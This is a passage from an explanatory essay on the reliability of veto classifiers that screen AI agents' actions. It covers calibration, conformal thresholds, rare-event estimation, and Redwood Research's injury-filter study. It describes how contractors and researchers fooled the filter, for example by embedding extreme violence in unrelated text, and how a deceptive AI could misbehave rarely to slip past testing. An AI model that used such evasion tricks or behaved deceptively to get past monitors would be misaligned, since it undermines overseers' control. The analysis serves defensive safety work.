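So the labels limit how low a rate developers can verify. To confirm a rate of one in 10,000, they have to keep mistaken objections well below that rate and know roughly what share of the harm their reviewers can see.

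### When a score is not a probability

Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 that wasn't meant to be the real chance of harm. A typical guard model chooses between the words "safe" and "unsafe", and its score is the relative weight it gives to "unsafe". Training on too many harmful examples also inflates the score. Lek and colleagues, for instance, trained their guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe.

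Elkan's correction for this follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds of harm, given the plan = (how common such plans are among harmful ones / how common they are among harmless ones) × odds of harm beforehand.

When a classifier is trained on balanced data, the prior odds are 1, so the odds implied by its score equal the likelihood ratio. To correct for the real base rate, developers only have to multiply those odds by the base-rate odds.

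Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a plan a score of 0.18%, and the base rate in use is 2.4%. The score converts to odds of 0.0018/0.9982, or about 0.0018, and the base rate to odds of 0.024/0.976, or about 0.0246. Multiplying them gives 0.000044, so the plan's real chance of being harmful is about 0.0044%, or one in 23,000. A filter meant to block plans with a real risk above one in 10,000 should accept it. For this classifier, that threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.4%.

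A probability adjusted for class balance is right only if nothing else changed between training and real use. Other things often do change because of how developers collect examples. If most of the harmful training plans were blatant, a subtle harmful plan gets too low a score. A suspicious plan also gets too low a score if developers filled the harmless half with suspicious-looking plans to make the classifier more discerning, because fewer harmless plans look like that in real use.

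The correction also carries over any error in the raw score. If the classifier gave 0.18% when it should have given 1.8%, the corrected probability would be 0.0044% when it should be 0.045%. The raw scores differ by less than two percentage points, but the filter accepts a plan whose true risk is above the threshold.

In one test in *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on tools for inspecting a model's predictions, resampling the data to balance the classes left predictions of the rare class severely overconfident. Keeping the natural imbalance can also distort probabilities. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses a simple linear classifier and finds that the rarer one class is, the more inflated and less calibrated its probabilities become.

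Developers can avoid relying on the formula by measuring how often each range of scores goes with actual harm. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, estimate this from labelled examples they set aside. They also use these examples to improve the classifier, which could make the results look better than they are, so they add a more conservative test. This approach is sensible at moderate probabilities, but confirming a probability of one in 10,000 again takes about 30,000 examples, all of them harmless and in the lowest range of scores.

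### Conformal calibration

Another approach gives up on interpreting the score and asks only that harmful plans tend to score higher than harmless ones. *Conformal calibration* uses harmful cases that the classifier didn't see in training to choose a threshold with a guaranteed average miss rate. It works as follows:

1. Collect n harmful plans and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
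3. Choose δ, the highest acceptable miss rate, and let k be the whole part of δ(n + 1).
4. Block every plan that scores at least as high as the k-th smallest score.

With n = 999 and δ = 0.001, δ(n + 1) is 1, so k is 1. The filter blocks every plan that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the 999 harmful plans. A new harmful plan brings the total to 1,000, and each is equally likely to have the lowest score. The filter misses the new plan only if that plan has the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is one in 1,000.

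With 998 plans, k would be zero, and the guarantee would hold only if the classifier blocked everything. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 10,000 without blocking everything requires at least 9,999 harmful plans.

This argument works for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. But the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor classifier ends up with a threshold so low that it blocks most harmless plans too. A single odd case can have the same effect. If labellers mistakenly mark a harmless plan as harmful and it gets the lowest of the 999 scores, the filter will block every plan that scores at least as high. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a poisoned burrito marked as harmless never enters the set of harmful cases, and the guarantee then doesn't cover burritos like it.

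The method needs *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new harmful plan with any calibration plan wouldn't change the statistics. This would hold if all the plans were random draws from the same stream. It can fail if the calibration plans came from last year's agent or if testers invented them, and it fails when a planner searches for plans with low scores.

The guarantee is also an average in two ways. First, it averages over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. A particular set of 999 plans may happen to contain no low-scoring ones, which leaves the filter's miss rate above one in 1,000. This happens about 37% of the time. The miss rate exceeds three in 1,000 about 5% of the time, which is the rule of three again. Developers who want 95% confidence in a miss rate of one in 1,000 therefore need about 3,000 harmful plans.

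Second, the bound averages over all kinds of harmful plan. If 1% of harmful plans involve an unusual danger, a filter that misses a tenth of those and none of the others has an overall miss rate of one in 1,000. One robot filter meets its average bound while missing one kind of hazard. Developers can calibrate separately for each kind of danger they know about, but each kind then needs its own 999 cases.

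A filter with a miss rate of one in 1,000 can still meet a target risk of one in 10,000, because the miss rate is the share of harmful plans that it accepts, while the risk is the share of accepted plans that are harmful. If 2.4% of plans are harmful and the filter blocks a quarter of the harmless ones, a miss rate of three in 1,000, the 95% upper bound from 999 harmful cases, leaves about one harmful plan among 10,000 accepted ones. Under these assumptions, 999 harmful cases can support a claim that would otherwise require 30,000 clean trials.

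At a base rate of 2.4%, developers would have to label about 42,000 plans to find 999 harmful ones, which is more work than checking 30,000. Conformal calibration saves labour only if they can get harmful cases with less work, such as by writing them, but then exchangeability is in doubt.

### Adjusting the filter during use

If the stream of plans keeps changing, developers could adjust the filter's strictness as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this for an agent that several weaker AI overseers watch. Each overseer scores every available action, and also a cautious default action such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's. The system picks the action with the highest value of

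usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much weight the overseers' concerns get. This is a softer restraint than a veto, but the same kind of rule could move a veto's threshold. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α).

Here α is the target rate of violations and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe actions to undo the increase from one violation, so if λ stays roughly level, one action in 20 is a violation.

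The proof of the guarantee is short. Over many steps, the total change in λ is η times the difference between the total loss and the loss that the target allows. But λ can't rise forever. Above some level, λ*, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, and the agent always takes the default action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. Since λ can rise at most one adjustment above that level, the average loss over T steps is at most

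α + ((λ* − λ(0))/η + 1)/T.

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, so it does not require exchangeability. The extra term shrinks as T grows.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices such as stealing or betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each action, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. Separate calls to Sonnet detected the violations. A choice counted as a violation only to the extent that the agent could have chosen something less bad. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

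| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets, and the agent lost no reward under the loosest target. At the 5% target, the violation rate was slightly too high, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. The bound allows such an overshoot. If λ* were 0.8, for example, an agent starting at λ = 0 could commit up to nine violations beyond its target, which is nine percentage points in a run of 100 steps.

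At a target of one in 10,000, those nine extra violations would be a serious problem. The long-run average could still come out right, but the extra term would take about 90,000 steps to shrink to the size of the target. Developers could start λ at its safest level, which cuts the allowance to one. But the rule lowers λ after every safe action, so the agent takes more and more risk until something goes wrong. Correcting λ after the violation is acceptable if the loss is a lie in an adventure game, but it is too late if the loss is a death or a wiped database with no backup.

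Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. They also show that random errors in the observed losses do little lasting damage if they average out to zero. But if each observation can be wrong by up to 0.01 in a consistent direction, the bound on violations rises by up to 0.01, a hundred times a target of one in 10,000. If losses are observed up to D steps late, up to D more violations can occur before the system reacts.

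Developers could instead let the rule learn in a sandbox, where a wiped database does no harm, and fix λ before real use. The guarantee would then apply only to the sandbox. They could also define the loss as a reviewer's objection before the action runs, but someone would have to review the actions in time to stop them, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

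If the planner is a language model, developers can estimate its failure rate without waiting for it to fail. Because they can run it many times, look inside it and alter it, they need far fewer samples than the rule of three requires.

Wu and Hilton did early work on estimating very small probabilities, using language models of one to four layers, tiny by current standards. They fed each model random text of a certain type, such as strings of Spanish words, and asked how often its top prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular rare one. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of text, and these were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the rare token entirely.

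The methods that worked best used *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a source where the event is more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives each of the same harmful answers a thousand times as often. In 500 samples from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a case, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

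Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any example of the event. Their main method for this splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible pair, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could be useful when searching for an example is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives one particular output is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy because the outputs behave as if random.

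Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found that the importance-sampling methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search never found an input that produced them. For a safety filter this is the worst kind of error, since it looks like proof that nothing can go wrong. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages, much as a chance of one in 10,000 can be split into four successive chances of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased, but the recombining method did better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily, so a designer of veto filters might reasonably prefer the recombining method.

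Later work has studied whole answers instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why one answer per question is a poor safety test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, and to 74% at least once when it had 10,000 tries at each. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

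Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often. In the setting where their results were easiest to verify, this was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with the retraining counted. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters. More generally, if the altered model fails very often in one way and hardly ever in another, the estimate may leave out the second way altogether.

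*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. The model writes many answers at once, and the method pauses it at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event and drop some of the others. To keep the totals right, it divides an answer's weight among its copies, so an unfinished answer with 1% of the total weight might become ten copies with 0.1% each. The estimate is correct on average even if the method is bad at choosing which answers to copy, although it will then vary more from run to run.

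These probabilities apply to a particular prompt or type of text, and they can change enormously with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

A developer needs to know how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce bad behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a small test set. It measures the probability that each test prompt will produce a certain bad behaviour, and finds that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent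 has halved, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. The actual method transforms the ten highest probabilities, fits a line to them and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they assumed that people would keep sending the same kinds of prompt, although real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

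Developers could use these methods to estimate how often a planner will produce a harmful plan that the veto classifier accepts. To count such plans, they need a judge that recognises harm the classifier misses. Angell and colleagues used AI judges and note that these make mistakes. If the judge misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the estimate for those kinds will be zero, however many samples the developers take.

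## How well did a very low threshold work in a careful test?

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, built the story filter mentioned earlier to see how close to perfect a veto classifier could get. On ordinary stories, the filter cut the share of continuations that contained an injury from about one in 40 to a few in 100,000. But people using an editing tool took only 26 minutes on average to fool the best version.

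Christiano proposed the project, which began in August 2021. Buck Shlegeris described its goal that year in *Redwood Research's current project*. He wanted a language model that would never continue a story by describing someone getting injured, and whose writing people would prefer to the unfiltered model's about half the time. He wasn't sure how literally to take "never", and suggested aiming for enough reliability that the team would have to invent something new to reach it. The team planned to train a classifier, then a single model that would imitate the filtered system without the repeated sampling. It later decided that the second step mattered little, so it never trained the generator against the filter.

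### The task and the labels

The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth that described no injury. Ziegler and colleagues defined an injury as new harm to a living person or animal, at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, as did a hint that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. The researchers chose this task because people without special training can judge it easily, but the rules for labellers still ran to eight pages, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* Hurting a vampire counted as an injury, for example, but hurting a skeleton did not.

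The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. The team took the stories in alphabetical order of file name, so most were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told AXRP that this may have narrowed the kinds of injury that came up in testing. The classifier was a smaller language model, with 304 million parameters.

The first training set contained 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of which described injuries. Injuries are much rarer than that in random fan fiction, so the team searched for likely passages, such as those with the word "sliced" and a weapon but no food. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team counted every "unsure" as an injury during training to make the classifier cautious. Because of a mix-up with the labelling company, the form for the final test had no "unsure" option,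 so labellers had to answer "yes" or "no" even when in doubt.

### Choosing the threshold by quality

The cost-based threshold requires a figure for the harm done by a miss, and it's hard to say how bad an injury in a made-up story is. The team instead looked for the strictest filter that readers would hardly notice.

Paid raters compared pairs of continuations for the same passage, with a tie counting as half a win for each. If filtering had no effect on quality, the filtered continuations would have a win rate of 50%. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%.

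The thresholds ranged from 0.174% to 0.208%. These are raw scores from a classifier trained on data that heavily overrepresented injuries, so the actual chance of injury at these thresholds was even lower. Shlegeris had already called an early version of the classifier "extremely uncalibrated" because its scores differed from the actual chance of injury in a similar way.

Standard training isn't designed for such a low threshold. It rewards a classifier as much for raising an injurious example's score from 50% to 100% as for raising it from 1% to 2%. With a threshold of 2%, only the second change affects what the filter blocks. The team tried several training objectives that put more weight on scores near the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others.

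### Results on ordinary stories

For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new continuations without selecting for violence. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled the 0.4% of cases where they disagreed. They labelled 2,447 continuations (2.4%) as injurious.

The team tested the original classifier and three others, whose training data included more and more examples that people had written to fool a classifier:

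| Training data | Threshold | Misses (of 2,447) | False-alarm rate | Injuries in filtered output | Quality (50% = no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% | 49.3% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% | 49.2% |
| Plus attacks made with an editing tool | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% | 49.4% |

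A classifier with two misses let through about one injury in 1,200. The share of injuries in the filtered output also depends on how often the filter rejects continuations, because the system keeps drawing until one passes. If the filter rejects 19 of every 20 continuations in a fight scene, it checks about 20 before accepting one, which gives it about 20 chances to miss an injury, compared with usually just one in a quiet scene.

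To allow for this, the team had the generator write 100 continuations for each relevant passage and estimated the share that the filter would accept. It then weighted each passage by the inverse of that share, so the fight scene would count 20 times. The correction was small. The final classifier had two misses among roughly 73,700 accepted continuations, which is an unweighted rate of 0.0027% and a weighted rate of 0.0022%.

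Shlegeris noticed that if the filter rejects 99 continuations and then accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about that one. He suggested that a filter could become stricter with each rejection.

Each of these rates is based on only two or three misses, so they are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals start at zero and end between 0.0056% and 0.01%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, two misses in 73,700 accepted outputs are barely enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below one in 10,000.

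Ziegler and colleagues suspect even these intervals are too narrow, because the test may not have found a few passages where the filter rejects nearly everything and then accepts an injury. By a rough calculation, a single miss on a passage with a weight of 100 would have raised the final classifier's estimated rate to about 0.1%, more than 40 times the reported figure.

However, the misses found were mild. Together, the four classifiers missed only four distinct continuations, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious, a line mentioning a character who had died. The final classifier caught that one but missed two others. One was a remark that someone "didn't look so good last time", which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk. In the other, a character may have died in a past life. So the final classifier may not have accepted anything in this test that most readers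 would call an injury, unless the labellers overlooked it too.

### Why the false alarms cost so little

The filter blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, yet raters barely noticed a difference. One reason is that the unfiltered continuation would usually have passed the filter. As Shlegeris pointed out, if the classifier accepts both continuations in a comparison, each is equally likely to have come from either system, so each should win half the time.

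The replacements were nearly as good as the continuations the filter rejected. The final classifier would have rejected about 26% of the unfiltered continuations, so the whole loss of quality must come from those cases. For the filtered continuations to win 49.4% of the time overall, they must have won about 47.7% of those cases.

Stories suit this approach because they can continue in many ways and a rejected sentence is easy to replace. Ziegler told AXRP that he would expect such a strict filter to do more damage on tasks that require steering towards a particular result. Raters also judged only one sentence at a time. Ziegler thought the filtered writing would probably become boring over a whole story.

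The choice of passages also contributed to the good result. Shlegeris estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so an average over random excerpts is a poor measure of how the filter affects violent scenes. In an example from Astral Codex Ten about a falling nuclear bomb, the only continuation that passed was an author's note saying that this was the writer's first fan fiction. For some passages in the team's own quality test, the filter rejected 100 continuations in a row, at which point the system gave up and the team counted a loss. For a user who wanted help with fight scenes, the filter would have reduced quality much more than it did on average.

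### When people tried to fool it

The team improved the classifier by paying contractors to attack it. At first the contractors wrote passages by hand, watching the score as they changed the text. GPT-3, a larger language model, then paraphrased their successful attacks to produce more examples. Later, contractors edited existing injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team replaced some ordinary training examples with the new attacks, keeping the training set the same size.

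The team had hoped to automate more of this work, but an automatic attacker can get a low score by changing the passage so that it no longer describes an injury, which doesn't fool the classifier. Someone still has to check for that. Ziegler told AXRP that if another model could do this check reliably, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find another failure:

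| Method | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes. A different pair of contractors checked that each successful attack in the main test with the tool contained an injury.

The training seems to have fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The final classifier blocked most attacks aimed at the earlier classifiers, and most attacks that fooled the final one also fooled the earlier ones. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat less blatant, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

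A doubling is small compared with the effect of searching deliberately for failures. The team estimated that finding one of the original classifier's failures by labelling random accepted outputs would cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Contractors without the tool took only about 50% longer, so most of the saving came from searching deliberately.

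The extra training also didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. Each classifier had only two or three misses, so the main test could easily have overlooked even a halving of the miss rate. But the team also compared the classifiers at higher thresholds, where all of them missed more injuries, and still found no noticeable difference. Performance on ordinary stories at least didn't get worse, which is reassuring because attacks had replaced about 11% of the ordinary training data.

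Most of the contractors' successful attacks only implied an injury. In one of the worst against the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he is dead. Researchers on the team found much more blatant failures. One researcher spent about an hour with the tool and got the filter to accept a passage where a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After the paper came out, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage where a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well below the threshold.

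Astral Codex Ten published several other glaring failures, with scores as low as 0.03%. Many surrounded a few words of extreme violence with text from gentler or unrelated genres. A threshold of 0.02% would have blocked those passages, but it would also have blocked more harmless ones, and an attacker could have kept editing until the score fell below the new threshold.

GPT-Neo would hardly ever write such passages by itself, so they are compatible with a failure rate of 0.002% on ordinary stories. The team considered accepting only attacks that the generator was likely to produce, but decided against it because the extra rule would have made the contractors' job harder and because a generator with aims of its own could choose to write something unusual. Ziegler described the attack test to AXRP as pretending to be the generator and asking how hard it would be to sneak something past the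 filter.

He also linked the two kinds of test to two ways that a deceptive AI system could misbehave. It could wait for a situation that clearly differed from its training, which searching for failures is meant to expose. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably pass testing but eventually do harm in wide use. Guarding against that requires an extremely low failure rate even on ordinary inputs.

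### The team's second thoughts

In its first public account, the team presented the project as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI much less likely. It later added a notice saying that the tone had been too positive for such limited results. The team had wanted a filter with no failures that anyone could find, and had fallen well short. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" on AXRP. But the team didn't think it had shown such a filter to be impossible, because its own choices might explain the failures.

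One likely problem was the classifier's size. In a follow-up check, the team applied a 50% cutoff to the final classifier's scores for attacks made with the editing tool that the team had kept out of training. At that cutoff, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the attacks harmless, although human labellers had marked most of them as injurious. At its real threshold of 0.18%, it blocked nearly all the injurious ones. Training had apparently raised the scores for these passages above 0.18% without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries.

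This fits the team's suspicion that the classifier had learned to recognize features particular to the contractors' attacks. If so, much of the apparent robustness gain would disappear against an attacker with a different style. The low threshold made the training look more successful than it was, because even a slightly raised score was enough for a veto. A larger model might have learned more from the roughly 6,400 human-written attacks, but the team didn't test one.

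The contractors' instructions probably also contributed. The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury faint or ambiguous, so the classifier was trained on few failures like the exploding eyes. Its ordinary training data included about 15,000 injuries, many of them presumably obvious, but the classifier lacked examples of obvious injuries in strange surroundings.

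Ziegler also blamed the broad definition of injury. He told AXRP that he wished the team had defined failure narrowly for the test and more broadly for training. The classifier would then have learned to block doubtful cases as a safety margin, and accepting one of them wouldn't have counted as a catastrophe. The same approach seems right for other veto classifiers. Counting "unsure" as an injury gave the team a broad definition for training, but the test had no narrower one, so its results mix faint hints of injury with violent deaths.

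The team also thought it had retrained the classifier too rarely. Contractors kept reusing tricks that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the editing tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new weaknesses, but the project provides no evidence of how soon they would have run out of weaknesses to find.

Other failures happened because the classifier misinterpreted the story. In an early example from Shlegeris, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation ends "And they were successful." Some classifiers detected no injury. Smaller language models continued the story as if nothing had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3 interpreted the ending correctly. Shlegeris didn't count this as a serious failure because he was mainly concerned about AI systems that do harm knowingly.

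But he also thought it might be better to have a classifier that blocks whatever it doesn't understand. That is surely the safer design for a veto classifier. The sentence about Fil, like the ricin burrito, passed because the classifier didn't give higher scores to text it couldn't understand. This is especially dangerous when the planner is more capable than the filter, since the planner may then recognize a plan as harmful when the filter can't. The generator in this project already had about nine times as many parameters as the classifier.

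Poor understanding can't explain all of the failures. In another of Shlegeris's examples, someone aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the story continues, "It had the effect that you'd expect." The generator's further sentences reflected that someone was hurt, but the classifier accepted the line. The man with the exploding eyes is an even clearer case, because the passage states outright that he died.

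### What larger classifiers change

The 2022 classifier is tiny by current standards, and a modern language model could easily work out what happened to Fil. Even GPT-3 found the injury in the exploding-eyes passage when a reader had it go through the text step by step, although it failed when the reader simply asked whether the passage contained an injury.

The team replied that this wasn't surprising, since the passage came from an attack on a different model. Testing whether GPT-3 made a more robust filter would require attacking it with the same tools and measuring how long it took to find a failure. New classifiers tend to look more robust than they are when tested on old attacks, for the same reason. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to perform much better but to leave the problem "qualitatively the same", because the best models still couldn't understand many things that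 people can. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, but better understanding doesn't guarantee that a classifier will resist a search for its mistakes.

The Claude Code classifier missed more than a tenth of the actions it should have blocked in Anthropic's tests, while the 2022 story filter missed only about 0.1% of injuries. Spotting an injury is easier than judging what a user has authorised, and the story filter was allowed far more false alarms, so its lower miss rate doesn't make it the better classifier. Still, the comparison shows that years of progress in language models don't guarantee a very low miss rate on a harder task.

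Anthropic's results are closer to those of Redwood's test on ordinary stories than to those of its contractors' attacks, because the commands and actions Anthropic tested did not come from a search for ones the classifier would accept.

Repeating Redwood's tests with a modern classifier would show how much has changed, but the test on ordinary stories would need to be far larger. If a new classifier caught all 2,447 injuries, we could conclude only that its miss rate was below about 0.12%, by the rule of three. The 2022 classifiers already had measured miss rates of around 0.1%, so even a perfect score would barely distinguish the new classifier from them. Measuring how long people take to fool it would be more informative, because people who are trying can find failures that almost never appear in 100,000 random stories.

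## What do false alarms cost?

A false alarm from the story filter did almost no harm, because the system could generate another sentence. Many agents can't replace a blocked plan so easily. And when harmful plans are rare, even an accurate filter will block far more good plans than bad ones.

Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches every harmful plan and blocks only 1% of the acceptable ones. Out of a million plans, it blocks all 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 acceptable ones, so only about 1% of its vetoes are right. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of vetoes that are right is

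b·(1 − m) / (b·(1 − m) + (1 − b)·f).

Half the vetoes would be right only if the false-alarm rate were about as low as the base rate, which here is one in 10,000. The story filter's task was easier because 2.4% of the continuations contained an injury, but still only about 9% of the final classifier's vetoes in the main test stopped an injury.

A filter with a very low cost-based threshold is meant to block plans that are almost certainly fine, so doing this doesn't make it a bad filter. In the example, the filter raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful plan it stops. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, stopping one harmful plan takes a little over eight hours, which is well worth it if the plan would have wiped a company's database. It is less worthwhile if the planner would have dropped the harmful plan anyway, and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*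 (2026) reports that this is common among the requests that safety monitors flag.

### Small rates over long tasks

Agents often take many steps to finish a task, and each step gives the filter another chance to object. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives 63% for a task of 100 steps. Other rates and lengths give the following chances of at least one false alarm:

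| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Claude Code's action classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.4% with its second stage and 8.5% without it. These rates cover only the steps that reach the classifier. Many steps don't reach it, because Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check.

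In practice, false alarms probably cluster. An agent working with an unfamiliar server might trigger five in one afternoon, while most other tasks run without any. If so, fewer tasks have false alarms than the table indicates, but the affected tasks have several each.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per checked action, about 10% of sessions with just 26 checked actions would include a denial even if the agent never did anything wrong.

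### What happens after a veto

The harm a false alarm does depends largely on what the agent does next. In Claude Code, a blocked agent can try another route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, as Anthropic explains. If each false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

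Recovery is harder if the filter blocks something the task requires. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a veto on agents that handle simulated customer requests to an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The filter uses handwritten rules, not a learned classifier. It blocks any change to a customer's records unless it can find a good enough way to undo the change. When it blocks a change, it replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

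They tested it with six language models in each of the three settings. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations, mostly with weaker models. One small model's score on airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462. But the score of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on shop tasks. The model with the best airline score did worse in all three settings.

The base rate of mistakes may explain this pattern. A weak agent makes many mistaken changes, so a filter that blocks irreversible changes prevents many errors. A strong agent makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the blocked changes are ones the customer wanted. Kang and colleagues are cautious about such explanations, partly because a model that starts with a high score also has more room to fall. The scores also don't measure prevented harm. But if the explanation is right, a fixed filter will become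 more of a nuisance as agents improve.

### When people have to answer the alarms

False alarms do more harm when a person has to deal with each one, because people learn to ignore alarms. Hospitals have studied this problem, known as *alarm fatigue*, for years. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were only messages on a screen, but nurses still heard 187 per bed per day.

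Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. A patient could set off a monitor's most urgent alarm by brushing their teeth. Even among 168 alarms that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues also describe a death reported in the press in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

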